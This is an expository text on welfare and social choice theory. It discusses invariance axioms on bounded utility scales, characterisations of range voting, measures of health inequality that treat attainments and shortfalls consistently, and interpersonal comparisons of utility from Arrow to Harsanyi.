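| Subtract (0.2, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.3, 0, 0) |
| Sort | (0, 0.1, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0.3) |
| Subtract (0, 0, 0.2) | (0, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.1) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0.1) |
| Subtract (0, 0, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The final vectors are identical, so they tie. Since no operation changed the ranking, A ties with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The subtractions only lower utilities, and never below 0, so every vector in the proof stays inside the interval. The first round puts a 0 in at least one of the two vectors at every position, and each later round adds at least one more 0, so n rounds are always enough for n people.

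The same procedure shows that B ties with a society where everyone has B's mean of 0.467. By weak Pareto, 0.5 for everyone is better than 0.467 for everyone, so A is better than B. The procedure can rank any two vectors by their means, because the mean of numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1.

Another proof in the same article does need a repair. It shows that a rule using only comparisons of utility levels must either always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off person when their interests conflict. One step moves everyone unaffected by the conflict to a level below both of these people, which is impossible within the interval if one of them is at 0. Replacing every utility x with x/2 + 0.25 beforehand fixes this, because it preserves all comparisons of levels and leaves room at both ends of the interval.

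### Shrinking towards either end

There are two natural ways to rescale utilities on a bounded scale. Multiplying u by a number k between 0 and 1 shrinks everyone's distance from 0. Shrinking everyone's distance from 1 by the same factor gives ku + (1 − k). If k is 0.8, A becomes (0.16, 0.48, 0.56) in the first case and (0.36, 0.68, 0.76) in the second.

If shrinking utilities towards 0 or towards 1 never changes a ranking, then neither does any shift that stays inside the interval. Suppose we add c to everyone's utility in u and v. Shrinking u towards 1 by the factor 1/(1 + c) gives (u + c)/(1 + c), and so does shrinking u + c towards 0 by the same factor. The same holds for v, so u and v are ranked the same way as u + c and v + c.

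For a shift of 0.25, the factor is 0.8. Adding 0.25 to A gives (0.45, 0.85, 0.95), and shrinking this towards 0 gives (0.36, 0.68, 0.76), the same result as shrinking A towards 1.

Conversely, either kind of shrinking, combined with shifts, gives the other. Shrinking u towards 0 and then adding 1 − k is the same as shrinking it towards 1. Nobody is above k after the first step, so the shift cannot push anyone past 1. Similarly, shrinking u towards 1 and then subtracting 1 − k is the same as shrinking it towards 0, and the shift cannot push anyone below 0.

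Any two of the three conditions (invariance to shrinking towards 0, to shrinking towards 1 and to shifts) imply the third. An observer who accepts scale invariance but not translation invariance must therefore think that the two ends of the scale differ in a morally relevant way. The product rule, for example, ranks B above A, and shrinking both towards 0 cannot change that. But shrinking both towards 1 by a factor of 0.8 reverses the ranking, giving A a product of 0.186 and B one of 0.184.

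### Range voting

Formally, range voting is the utilitarian sum on a bounded scale, with voters' scores for a candidate in place of people's utilities. Macé, whose working paper appeared in a journal in 2018, proves that for three or more voters it is the only ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, separability and two invariance conditions:

- Contraction invariance: if u and v tie, then αu and αv tie for every α between 0 and 1.
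- Symmetry invariance: if u and v tie, then 1 − u and 1 − v tie, where 1 − u replaces each score by its distance from 1.

For continuous rules that satisfy weak Pareto, contraction invariance is equivalent to scale invariance, even though it covers only ties. Each vector ties with one that gives everyone the same utility. Shrinking preserves these ties, and weak Pareto ranks the equal-utility vectors in the same order after shrinking as before.

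Majority Judgment, a method that compares candidates by their median grade, violates separability. Suppose one voter rates candidate X "Good" and candidate Y "Very Good", and another rates X "Poor" and Y "Very Poor". If a third voter rates both "Excellent", X's median is "Good" and Y's is "Very Good", so Y wins. If the third voter instead rates both "To Reject", X's median is "Poor" and Y's is "Very Poor", so X wins.

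Even without the two invariance conditions, the rule must add up an increasing function f of the scores, as on an unbounded scale. Macé gives a new proof of this that uses the ends of the scale. It sets f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, then finds the score z such that (z, z) ties with (0, 1), so f(z) must be 1/2. Macé compares this to finding how mass is spread along an uneven stick by using a balance to find the point where both parts weigh the same, then dividing each part in the same way, and so on.

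Under the square-root rule, for instance, z is 0.25. The score with a value of 1/4 is 0.0625, because (0.0625, 0.0625) ties with (0, 0.25). The score with a value of 3/4 is 0.5625. Continuity determines the values in between.

The two invariance conditions force f to be a straight line. Let (z, z) tie with (0, 1), with all other voters giving 0 in both cases. By symmetry invariance, (1 − z, 1 − z) ties with (1, 0). The other voters now give 1 in both cases, but by separability this makes no difference. By anonymity, (1, 0) ties with (0, 1), so (1 − z, 1 − z) ties with (z, z). Strong Pareto then requires z = 1/2, so f(1/2) = 1/2. The same argument, starting from (x, 1 − x), shows that f(x) + f(1 − x) = 1 for every score x.

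Since (1/2, 1/2) ties with (0, 1), contraction invariance implies that the halved pairs (1/4, 1/4) and (0, 1/2) also tie, so f(1/4) = 1/4. By symmetry, f(3/4) = 3/4. Halving again gives f(1/8) = 1/8 and f(3/8) = 3/8, and symmetry gives f(5/8) = 5/8 and f(7/8) = 7/8. Repeating these steps gives f(x) = x for every fraction in the interval whose denominator is a power of 2, and continuity extends this to every score.

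Macé shows that none of the conditions is redundant. Summing the squares of the scores satisfies all but symmetry invariance. Summing an S-shaped function of the scores, 2x² up to 1/2 and 1 − 2(1 − x)² above it, satisfies all but contraction invariance. Under this rule (0.5, 0.5) ties with (0, 1), but after every score is halved, the totals are 0.25 and 0.5. A rank-weighted sum with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 satisfies all but separability.

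Macé defends symmetry invariance by saying that a score of a in favour of a candidate is also a score of 1 − a against, and that the rule should treat the two alike. This is reasonable for votes, but for welfare the axiom excludes any general preference for equality, even without separability. Suppose that (0, 1) is worse than (0.5, 0.5) and as good as (w, w) for some w below 0.5. Then, by symmetry invariance, (1, 0) is as good as (1 − w, 1 − w), which is better than (0.5, 0.5). This contradicts anonymity, which makes (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally good. An egalitarian who accepts all the other axioms should therefore reject this one.

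The theorem doesn't need it, however, because translation invariance can take its place. Let (z, z) again tie with (0, 1), so that f(z) = 1/2. Shrinking and shifting this tie gives three more:

- Halving gives 2f(z/2) = f(1/2).
- Halving and adding 1/2 gives 2f(z/2 + 1/2) = f(1/2) + 1.
- Halving and adding z/2 gives 2f(z) = f(z/2) + f(z/2 + 1/2).

The left side of the last equation is 1, and by the other two, its right side is f(1/2) + 1/2. So f(1/2) = 1/2 = f(z), and z = 1/2. Since (1/2, 1/2) ties with (0, 1), we can shrink and shift this tie to show that, for any two scores x and y, the score halfway between them has the average of their values. A continuous function with this property is a straight line. This version of the theorem doesn't require symmetry between the ends of the scale. The rank-weighted sum that favours the worse off violates only separability.

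### A few grades instead of an interval

Many bounded scales have only a few grades, such as "Reject", "Major Revision", "Minor Revision" and "Accept" for journal articles. The gap between neighbouring grades cannot be shrunk, because no grade lies between them. On these scales, the bound does allow extra rules.

Macé gives an example, adapted from work by Sertel and Slinko, of a ranking for two voters and grades from 1 to 4. It satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and separability, and ranks (2, 2) above (1, 3), (1, 4) above (2, 3), and (3, 3) above (2, 4). No rule that adds up a value for each grade can produce all three rankings. The three better pairs together contain the grades 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and so do the three worse pairs, so their total values are equal, but the better pairs would need a higher total.

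Continuity excludes leximin on the interval but not on a finite scale, where every ranking is continuous. On a finite scale, leximin can even be written as a sum of values. With three voters and four grades, for example, the grades can have the values 0, 9, 12 and 13, so that (2, 2, 2) scores 27 and (1, 4, 4) scores 26. Raising one voter from the bottom grade to the second adds 9, while the other two lose at most 4 each, or 8 in total, by dropping from the top grade to the second.

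Instead of scaling, Macé uses a condition called compensation. If one voter raises a candidate's grade by one step and another lowers it by one step, the candidate's position does not change. Compensation and strong Pareto leave only evaluative voting, which numbers the grades consecutively and adds up the numbers. But assuming compensation already amounts to assuming most of this result, because it implies that the step from "Reject" to "Major Revision" counts for as much as the step from "Minor Revision" to "Accept", which an editor may well deny.

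A second theorem replaces compensation with anonymity and a version of individual shifts. If a voter raises both candidates' grades by one step, the ranking of the candidates must not change. Milnor's subtractions still work, because subtracting whole steps leaves whole steps. Only the end of the proof changes, since the mean of several grades may not be a grade. Instead of using the mean, we can lower grades in the vector with the higher total until the totals match. The lowered vector ties with the other one, so by strong Pareto the vector with the higher total is better.

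### Why ballots should have a bound

Macé takes the interval from 0 to 1 as given. Pivato (2014), in *Formal utilitarianism and range voting*, gives a reason for having a bound, similar to Aziz's point about enormous reports. A bound prevents what Pivato calls a minority override, in which one voter's numbers outweigh everybody else's. Under range voting, if 99 voters score x at 0.6 and y at 0.5, x leads by 9.9, and the hundredth voter can reduce that lead by at most 1.

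Pivato characterises range voting by the absence of minority overrides and several other conditions, explained in *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting*. The rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. If enough copies of one group of voters join the electorate, that group must decide the result, though the others may break ties. The rule must also be as expressive as possible. One rule is at least as expressive as another if it allows every ballot the other allows and gives the same results when voters use only those ballots. Range voting is more expressive than approval voting, in which every score is 0 or 1.

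The remaining condition, reinforcement, requires that if two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, the combined group must choose that winner too. Pivato (2013), in *Variable-population voting rules*, shows that, given a form of equal treatment of candidates, only scoring rules satisfy reinforcement. Scoring rules convert each ballot into points for the candidates and add up the points.

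Reinforcement is stronger than separability, as the example with four grades shows. Suppose three pairs of voters give candidate X the grades (2, 2), (1, 4) and (3, 3), and candidate Y the grades (1, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 4). Each pair ranks X above Y. But together the six voters give X and Y the same six grades, so by anonymity the candidates must tie.

Macé points out that Pivato's theorem does not distinguish between range voting and other rules that add up an increasing function of the scores. If a rule adds up square roots, a voter can give a candidate half a point by writing 0.25 instead of 0.5, and so can express just as much. Pivato's conditions therefore justify the bound on scores, while Macé's invariance conditions determine how much the scores between the ends count.

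Both results matter less in practice if voters are strategic. With only two candidates, every voter who prefers one of them does best to score that candidate 1 and the other 0. Macé reports Núñez and Laslier's result that, in a large electorate of strategic voters, evaluative voting leads to the same outcomes as approval voting. But in an experiment during the 2012 French presidential election, many voters used the middle grades.

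### What including 0 changes

The ceiling doesn't weaken scale invariance, because scaling utilities down never pushes anyone above it. The floor matters because anyone at 0 stays there when utilities are rescaled, and some of the rules that scale invariance allows for positive utilities fail once someone can be at 0.

The product rule ranks (x, 0.5) above (x/4, 1) for every x between 0 and 1, since the products are 0.5x and 0.25x. As x approaches 0, the pairs approach (0, 0.5) and (0, 1). By continuity, (0, 0.5) must then be at least as good as (0, 1), but by strong Pareto, (0, 1) is better. The same conflict arises for every power mean with a negative δ, since each gives the same ranking.

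One option is to keep continuity and give up strong Pareto, letting (0, 0.5) tie with (0, 1) as the product rule does. Another is to keep strong Pareto and give up continuity, by first counting how many people are above 0 and multiplying the utilities of those people only when the counts are equal. This ranks (0, 1) above (0, 0.5), but it also ranks (0.01, 0.01) above (0, 1), and that ranking reverses if both people fall from 0.01 to 0.

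An analyst might also replace each 0 with a small positive number, but the choice of number affects the ranking. If 0 becomes 0.01, the product rule ranks (0, 1) above (0.05, 0.05), because the products are 0.01 and 0.0025. If 0 becomes 0.001, the order reverses.

If we require continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability on the whole interval, the only scale-invariant rules are those that sum u^δ with δ above 0. These can still give strong priority to people near the bottom. With δ at 0.1, the equal equivalent of (0, 1) is about 0.001. The Kolm–Pollak rules cause no difficulty at 0 because their weights are always finite.

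The same conflict explains why, in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, no weighted product satisfies both continuity and strong Pareto once utilities can be 0. *Nash social welfare orderings* allows utilities of any sign and considers which rules remain when continuity is weakened. One of its weaker conditions requires every closed and bounded set of utility vectors to contain a best one. The rule that counts people with utility above 0 before multiplying meets this condition on the interval.

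A bounded scale can also have 0 in its interior. Suppose utilities run from −1 to 1, where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. We can shrink any list of real numbers towards 0 until it fits this scale, so the theorems for unrestricted utilities apply, including the one that leaves only dictatorships when people's units differ. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a short proof of that theorem. In that case, only dictatorships are possible when 0 is in the middle of the scale, whereas other weighted products are possible when 0 is at the bottom.

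## Which end of the scale counts as zero

Suppose two people have utilities of (0.1, 0.2) in one outcome and (0.8, 0.9) in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. If we compare the ratios of their utilities, the first outcome is far more unequal, because one person has twice as much as the other, whereas in the second the better-off person has only an eighth more. If we compare the ratios of their shortfalls from 1, the second outcome is far more unequal, because the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.1, compared with 0.9 and 0.8 in the first. The absolute gap is 0.1 in both outcomes, whichever end of the scale we measure from.

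Scaling requires a zero point, and either end of a bounded scale could serve as one. Economists who study income can ignore this problem because income has no upper limit, but health economists have to deal with it because survival rates, vaccination rates and most health scores have a maximum. Their debate is mostly about measures of inequality, but it also applies to welfare rules, since a rule is scale invariant exactly when its relative index of inequality stays the same under proportional changes.

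### Australia and Sweden

Clarke, Gerdtham and colleagues (2002), in *On the measurement of relative and absolute income-related health inequality*, compared the two countries on the eight scales of a standard health questionnaire, the SF-36. They used the concentration index, which measures how far good health is concentrated among people with higher incomes. The index weights each person's health, with weights rising from negative for the poorest to positive for the richest, then divides the sum by average health. When Clarke and colleagues converted the scores into measures of ill health, the ranking of the two countries reversed on two of the eight scales. It did not reverse on any scale with the generalised index, which leaves out the division by average health.

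*Measuring Socioeconomic Inequality in Health, Health Care and Health Financing* (Erreygers and Van Ourti, 2010) gives an example of how dividing by the average causes the trouble. Three people, from poorest to richest, have health of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and then each gains 0.2. The concentration index of health falls from 0.074 to 0.056 because average health has risen. The index of shortfalls doubles in size from 0.111 to 0.222 because the average shortfall has halved. The generalised index stays at 0.044 in size, whether calculated from health or from shortfalls.

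### One measure for both ends

Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, derived two indicators that have the same value for attainments as for shortfalls. One is related to the Gini index and the other to the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Lambert and Zheng (2011), in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality*, required only consistency, meaning that if one population has more unequal attainments than another, it should also have more unequal shortfalls.

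*Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* (Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky, 2025) proves that the two requirements are equivalent, although this one sounds weaker. In the opening example, the shortfalls in (0.1, 0.2) are 0.9 and 0.8, which are the utilities in (0.8, 0.9), and vice versa. If a consistent measure ranked (0.1, 0.2) as more unequal, it would also have to rank the shortfalls in (0.1, 0.2) as more unequal, and therefore (0.8, 0.9) as more unequal. This is a contradiction, so the measure must rank the two equally. The same argument applies to any outcome and its mirror image.

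Lambert and Zheng tested a broad family of inequality concepts, from the absolute view through various compromises to the relative view, and found that only the absolute view is consistent between attainments and shortfalls. On the relative view, (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6) are equally unequal, since one person has three times as much as the other in both. But the shortfalls are (0.9, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.4), and the second pair is more unequal. Lambert and Zheng prove that on the relative and compromise views, whenever two outcomes have equally unequal attainments, the one with the lower average has less unequal shortfalls. The absolute view avoids this because it uses only deviations from the average, and switching to shortfalls changes their signs but not their sizes.

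An absolute index can still be inconsistent if it treats deviations above and below the average differently. The minimum rule's index, the average minus the lowest utility, is 0.3 for A = (0.2, 0.6, 0.7) but 0.2 for A's shortfalls, (0.8, 0.4, 0.3). The rank-weighted sum with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 gives 0.083 in both cases because, compared with equal weights, it adds as much weight to the lowest rank as it takes from the highest.

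If we also want to split inequality into within-group and between-group parts, only the variance remains. Suppose the first person in A lives in one region and the other two live in another. The variance of A is 0.0467, of which 0.0450 comes from the difference between the regional averages and 0.0017 from the difference within the second region. Switching to shortfalls changes none of these numbers.

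Consistency has an ethical drawback, though. In a 2010 lecture with the same title as their article, Lambert and Zheng considered the idea that a transfer reduces inequality more if it is among the badly off. Start from (0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9). Moving 0.1 from the person at 0.3 to the person at 0.1 gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9), while moving 0.1 from the person at 0.9 to the person at 0.7 gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8). Many egalitarians would prefer the transfer at the bottom, but the two results are mirror images, so a consistent measure must rank them equally. Lambert and Zheng explain that a preference for transfers at the low end makes sense for a good, such as health, but not for a bad, such as ill health.

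Erreygers and Van Ourti reach a similar conclusion for indices of the concentration type. Such an index is a weighted sum of people's health multiplied by a function of average health, m. For the index to stay the same when everyone's health changes in the same proportion, the function must be proportional to 1/m. For its size not to depend on which end of the scale counts as zero, the function must take the same value at m and 1 − m, which 1/m does not. The generalised index uses a constant function, so it meets the second condition but not the first. Erreygers's own index is a multiple of the generalised index.

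The economist Adam Wagstaff's alternative uses 1/(m(1 − m)), which has the same value whether health is measured from the bottom or the top of the scale. In the example where three people each gain 0.2, Wagstaff's index rises from 0.185 to 0.278. Erreygers and Van Ourti find this hard to justify, because all the differences in health are unchanged and all the ratios have moved closer to 1. But the ratios of the shortfalls have moved further from 1, from 5:4:3 to 3:2:1, so the rise looks perverse only when health is measured from the bottom of the scale.

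### Doubts about consistency

According to *Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality* (2016), Lambert and Zheng's condition combines two demands. The first, that our rankings of attainments and shortfalls agree, is a requirement of rationality, since both describe the same people. The second, that we use the same formula for both, is too strong. Without the second demand, every measure is admissible. For example, someone who divides the standard deviation by the average attainment can, when given shortfalls, divide it by 1 minus the average shortfall and always get the same number.

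This removes the contradiction, but the observer must still decide which end gets the simple formula. Allanson and Petrie (2012), in *On the Choice of Health Inequality Measure for the Longitudinal Analysis*, see this as an ethical decision about which changes in health leave inequality unchanged. Suppose a poor person has health of 0.7, a rich person has 0.9, and both lose 0.1. The ratio of their health moves from 7:9 to 6:8, so inequality measured from the bottom of the scale has risen. The ratio of their shortfalls moves from 3:1 to 2:1, so inequality measured from the top has fallen. On the absolute view, inequality is unchanged because the gap is still 0.2.

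Allanson and Petrie support the view from the top with a principle from the Marmot Review, a 2010 report on health inequalities in England that recommends action for everyone in proportion to how disadvantaged they are. A programme that halved all shortfalls would turn (0.7, 0.9) into (0.85, 0.95). The ratio of shortfalls would stay at 3:1, so the programme is neutral when measured from the top, although it halves the gap in health. This standard is demanding, because an equal gain of 0.05 for both people would raise the ratio to 5:1 and count as an increase in inequality. Allanson and Petrie extend Kolm's labels and call the view from the top "extreme leftist".

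They applied both views, among others, to 9,258 people in Britain whose health was surveyed in 1999 and 2004. Average health fell from about 0.81 to 0.80 on a scale from death to full health, and the losses were mainly among the poor. Inequality rose on every measure. Changes in health accounted for 15.9 per cent of the inequality in 2004 when measured from the bottom and 11.5 per cent when measured from the top. The measures agreed on the direction only because the losses were concentrated among the poor. If everyone had lost the same amount, the losses would have increased inequality measured from the bottom and reduced it measured from the top.

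In *Understanding the vertical equity judgements underpinning health inequality measures*, Allanson and Petrie (2012) conclude that researchers should not choose a measure for its analytical convenience, and that the right choice may differ between gains and losses. For example, an egalitarian might want equal gains when health improves but proportional losses when it declines. They also call for research into which distributions people prefer. Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements*, warn that researchers can easily present whichever measure best supports their conclusion.

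Kjellsson and Gerdtham (2013), in *Lost in Translation*, treat the two relative views as the extremes of a range of defensible positions. Much as Krtscha did for incomes, they imagine health improving a little at a time. A fixed share of each small gain goes to people in proportion to their attainments, and the rest in proportion to their shortfalls. If the shares are equal, inequality stays constant as two people's health levels go from (0.1, 0.2) to about (0.43, 0.57) and then to (0.8, 0.9). The gap widens until average health reaches the middle of the scale and then narrows. This compromise treats the two ends of the scale alike without adopting the absolute view.

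### The most unequal outcome at each average

Permanyer and colleagues reach a similar pattern from a different idea. On a bounded scale, the average limits how unequal an outcome can be. If ten people share one cake, the most unequal division gives it all to one person, but if nobody can have more than half a cake, it gives two people half each. We can find the most unequal outcome by moving utility from worse-off to better-off people until no further transfer is possible. Everyone, except perhaps one person, is then at the top or bottom of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, (0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8) becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), and (0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9) becomes (0, 0.2, 1, 1).

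Measures of inequality can disagree about how to compare the most unequal outcomes at different averages. Suppose that 10 of 100 people have the best possible health and 90 the worst, and that 10 more then move from worst to best. The standard deviation rises from 0.3 to 0.4, while the coefficient of variation falls from 3 to 2. Philosophers and economists have found reasons to say that inequality has risen and reasons to say that it has fallen. The 80 people still in the worst health are more isolated in their misfortune, but good health is no longer limited to so few.

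Permanyer and colleagues reject both verdicts and propose the maximality principle, under which all such extreme outcomes are equally unequal. They point out that we already assign the same inequality to all perfectly equal outcomes, whatever their average, and that no transfer can make an extreme outcome more unequal. They also borrow an analogy from the philosopher Larry Temkin, that two judges who took bribes in every case may be equally corrupt even if one tried fewer cases.

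Their other axioms are mostly familiar. The measure must be anonymous, rise with transfers from worse off to better off, equal zero under perfect equality and be consistent between the two ends of the scale. It must also stay the same when the same shift or change of unit is applied to every number, including the ends of the scale. Such a change only relabels the scale, so this axiom does not imply translation invariance, which applies when everyone's life improves by the same amount on a fixed scale.

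Permanyer and colleagues prove that every measure satisfying these axioms increases with a single ratio, which is usually observed inequality divided by the greatest inequality possible at the same average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation can be at most √(m(1 − m)), where m is the average, so the normalised standard deviation is

σ / √(m(1 − m)).

The inequality score is 0.43 for A and 0.19 for B = (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The formula is based on the assumption that copying a whole population leaves inequality unchanged. With two people and an average of 0.25, no outcome is more unequal than (0, 0.5). But copying both people gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which is less unequal than (0, 0, 0, 1), an outcome with the same average. The score for (0, 0.5) is therefore 0.58, and the maximum of 1 occurs only when everyone is at 0 or 1.

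This means the measure does not register progress when health is all or nothing. If we count each person as either vaccinated or not, inequality is at its maximum whether half the population is unvaccinated or only one person in a million. Temkin's analogy does not settle the matter, because the judge who tried more cases wronged more people. Someone who objects to inequality because of what it does to the badly off will care how many people are badly off.

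### Child survival and hepatitis B vaccination

Permanyer and colleagues avoid the all-or-nothing problem in their data by comparing national rates, with each country weighted equally. The table shows the average rate and the trend in inequality between countries.

| Indicator | Average rate | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Normalised standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival to age 5, 201 countries, 1950–2015 | 0.80 to 0.97 | Falls throughout | Falls throughout | Stable until about 1990, then falls |
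| Infant survival, 201 countries, 1950–2015 | 0.87 to 0.98 | Falls throughout | Falls throughout | Stable until about 1990, then falls |
| Hepatitis B immunisation, 152 countries, 1990–2012 | 0.04 to 0.88 | Rises, then falls | Falls throughout | Stable at first, then falls |

Much of the disagreement arises because the average limits how large the standard deviation can be. With an average survival rate of 0.80, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.40, and with an average of 0.97 it cannot exceed 0.17, so the limit fell as average survival rose. For immunisation, the limit rose from 0.20 to 0.50 as the average approached one half, then fell to 0.32. The standard deviation also rose and then fell, but that alone is weak evidence about whether vaccines were spreading fairly.

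The square of the normalised standard deviation is the product of the coefficients of variation of attainments and shortfalls. From 1950 to about 1990, the normalised standard deviation of child survival was stable while relative inequality in survival fell, so relative inequality in child mortality must have risen. Richer data would not settle whether the world became more or less equal in those decades, because survival rates were converging while the countries with the highest death rates were falling proportionally further behind.

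### Priority from the bottom or from the top

Which end of the scale counts as zero determines where a welfare rule gives the most priority to the worse off. The product rule is scale invariant when utility is measured from the bottom. A rule that squares each person's shortfall from the top and prefers the lower total is scale invariant when utility is measured from the top. The table compares both with the Kolm–Pollak rule (λ = 0.4) on the leaky transfer that takes 0.2 from the better-off person and gives 0.12 to the worse-off one.

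| | Product | Squared shortfalls | Kolm–Pollak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person at 0.1 relative to one at 0.5 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Weight of a person at 0.5 relative to one at 0.9 | 1.8 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Policy starting from (0.1, 0.5) | Better | Worse | Better |
| Policy starting from (0.5, 0.9) | Worse | Better | Better |

The product and the squared shortfalls are opposites, whereas the Kolm–Pollak rule treats both pairs alike.

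Abu-Zaineh and Abul Naga (2021), in *Bread and Social Justice*, show that exponential rules like Kolm–Pollak don't require choosing which end of the scale counts as zero. Each exponential rule for attainments gives the same ranking as the exponential rule for shortfalls with the opposite parameter sign. The rankings match because replacing u with 1 − s, where s is the shortfall, multiplies every term of the sum by the same constant. For the same reason, it doesn't matter where the upper end lies.

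This is useful when the ends are uncertain. Abu-Zaineh and Abul Naga study women with a body mass index above 24.9 in five Arab countries, and take 60 as the upper limit for survival. On their relative index, health was most unequal in Egypt and least unequal in Morocco when measured as distance from 60, but least unequal in Egypt when measured as excess over 24.9. Egypt had the highest average body mass index, at 32.4, so its women had the smallest average distance from 60 and the largest average excess over 24.9. The absolute indices ranked the countries the same way with either measure.

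If a ranking is unchanged by proportional rescaling from either end of the scale, it is also translation invariant. Consistency between the ends is weaker and requires only that the ranking be the same whichever end counts as zero. The normalised standard deviation is consistent in this sense, but it falls from 0.14 to 0.10 when (0.1, 0.2) is shifted to (0.45, 0.55).

Building a welfare rule on this measure is hard, however. Suppose we subtract a fifth of the measure from average utility. Two people at 0.01 then have a welfare of 0.010. If one rises to 0.012 and the other to 0.03, both are better off, but welfare falls to 0.008. This happens because, near the ends of the scale, a tiny gap is a large part of the greatest gap possible. Subtracting a fixed fraction of the absolute Gini index avoids this problem and gives a rank-weighted sum that satisfies both axioms.

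An observer who sees a moral difference between the ends has reason to keep scaling from one end and drop translation invariance. For vaccination, one might start from the top, arguing that everyone is entitled to full coverage and each shortfall is a failure to provide it. This is harder to defend for whole lives. Starting from the top would give someone at 0.5 five times the weight of someone at 0.9, but someone at 0.1, close to the worst possible life, less than twice the weight of someone at 0.5. If closeness to the worst possible life matters most, 0 is the natural starting point, which supports the Atkinson rules.

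## Whether a common scale can be known

Welfare rules need everyone's numbers to lie on the same scale, whichever end counts as zero. Translation invariance and homogeneity concern changes to everyone's numbers at once, such as adding 0.1 to each or halving each. If Ann's 0.6 and Ben's 0.6 stand for lives of different quality, the same arithmetic can be a large change for one of them and a small change for the other. Economists have long disagreed about whether anyone could know that two people's numbers represent the same welfare, and survey researchers have recently begun to measure how differently people use the same scale.

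### Ends and steps

Ben's 0 and 1 may stand for better or worse lives than Ann's, and a rise of 0.1 may be a larger gain for one of them than for the other. Either problem can occur without the other. A rise of 0.1 can be the same gain for both even if Ben's scale starts at a better life, and the two scales can share both ends even if a rise of 0.1 is a larger gain for Ben than for Ann near the bottom and a smaller one near the top.

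Suppose Ann reports a utility of 0.5 for option X and 0.8 for option Y, while Ben reports 0.8 for X and 0.4 for Y. The table converts Ben's reports to Ann's scale under four assumptions about how he uses his own scale.

| Ben's reports | Ben's utility on Ann's scale, X and Y | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Ann's scale | 0.8 and 0.4 | X, by 1.3 to 1.2 | X, by 0.5 to 0.4 |
| Are all 0.2 too low | 1.0 and 0.6 | X, by 1.5 to 1.4 | Y, by 0.6 to 0.5 |
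| Cover half the range, so his 1 is her 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.2 | Y, by 1.0 to 0.9 | X, by 0.4 to 0.2 |
| Share both ends, but his 0.25 is her 0.5 (a square root) | 0.89 and 0.63 | Y, by 1.43 to 1.39 | Y, by 0.63 to 0.5 |

Ann reports a utility of 0.5 in option X and 0.8 in option Y, while Ben reports 0.8 in X and 0.4 in Y, so the reported total favours X. If Ben's scale covers only half the range of lives that Ann's covers, Y is better, because Ben's loss of 0.4 is only 0.2 on Ann's scale and she gains 0.3. If instead Ben's reports are all 0.2 too low, the sum still ranks the options correctly, because the error is the same in both. Comparing the minimums, however, wrongly favours X, because Ben's reported 0.4 in Y is below Ann's 0.5 in X, when his true utility in Y is 0.6.

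If the two axioms are read as claims about real changes in people's lives, translation invariance requires people's units to match, and homogeneity requires their zeros to match. Suppose Ann's reports are accurate but Ben's are all 0.2 too low. Adding 0.1 to both people's reports still represents an equal gain for both, but halving the reports does not halve Ben's welfare, since a drop in his report from 0.4 to 0.2 means a drop in his welfare from 0.6 to 0.4. If Ben's scale instead has the same zero as Ann's but covers half the range, halving the reports does halve both people's welfare, but adding 0.1 to each report raises Ann's welfare by 0.1 and Ben's by only 0.05. If Ben's scale is curved, neither kind of change means the same for both people.

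### Arrow's denial

Arrow held in 1951 that comparing one person's utility with another's has no meaning. The usual argument is that choices are our only evidence about utility, and Ben would make exactly the same choices if we multiplied all his utilities by ten. No observation could then show whether his gains are larger than Ann's. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Baccelli (2022) recounts how Arrow restated his impossibility theorem as the claim that, if we exclude comparisons between people, any satisfactory method that handles a wide range of preferences must be either imposed or dictatorial. In the 1970s several theorists turned this into the slogan that society must either compare people's welfare or accept a dictator.

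Most theorists now reject the slogan. A rule can also avoid Arrow's conclusion by letting other options affect how two options rank, for example by normalising each person's utilities by their best and worst options. Baccelli answers that such rules still compare people's welfare, because giving equal weight to everyone's step from worst to best already decides how Ann's gains compare with Ben's.

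Baccelli also separates the question whether social choice needs comparisons from the question whether anyone can make them. Two people may agree that it needs them, but one may despair because he thinks comparisons are impossible, while the other sees no difficulty because we make them every day. Everyday comparisons are awkward for Arrow, because almost everyone would say that a person with a broken leg is suffering more than a person with a paper cut, and it is hard to believe that this means nothing. Arrow's later complaint was milder. In an interview published in 1987, quoted in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, he had no objection to adding utilities if there was something to add, but "I have nowhere those utilities come from".

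### Trading places

Harsanyi suggested that they might come from an observer who imagines living Ann's life with Ann's tastes, then Ben's life with Ben's tastes, and asks which would be better. The observer can use gambles to turn the answers into numbers. Suppose the observer finds Ben's worst life as bad as Ann's worst, and Ben's best life as good as a coin toss between Ann's best and worst lives. Then Ben's 0 equals 0 on Ann's scale and his 1 equals 0.5 on hers, as in the third row of the table. A few such judgements fix both the ends and the steps of Ben's scale relative to Ann's.

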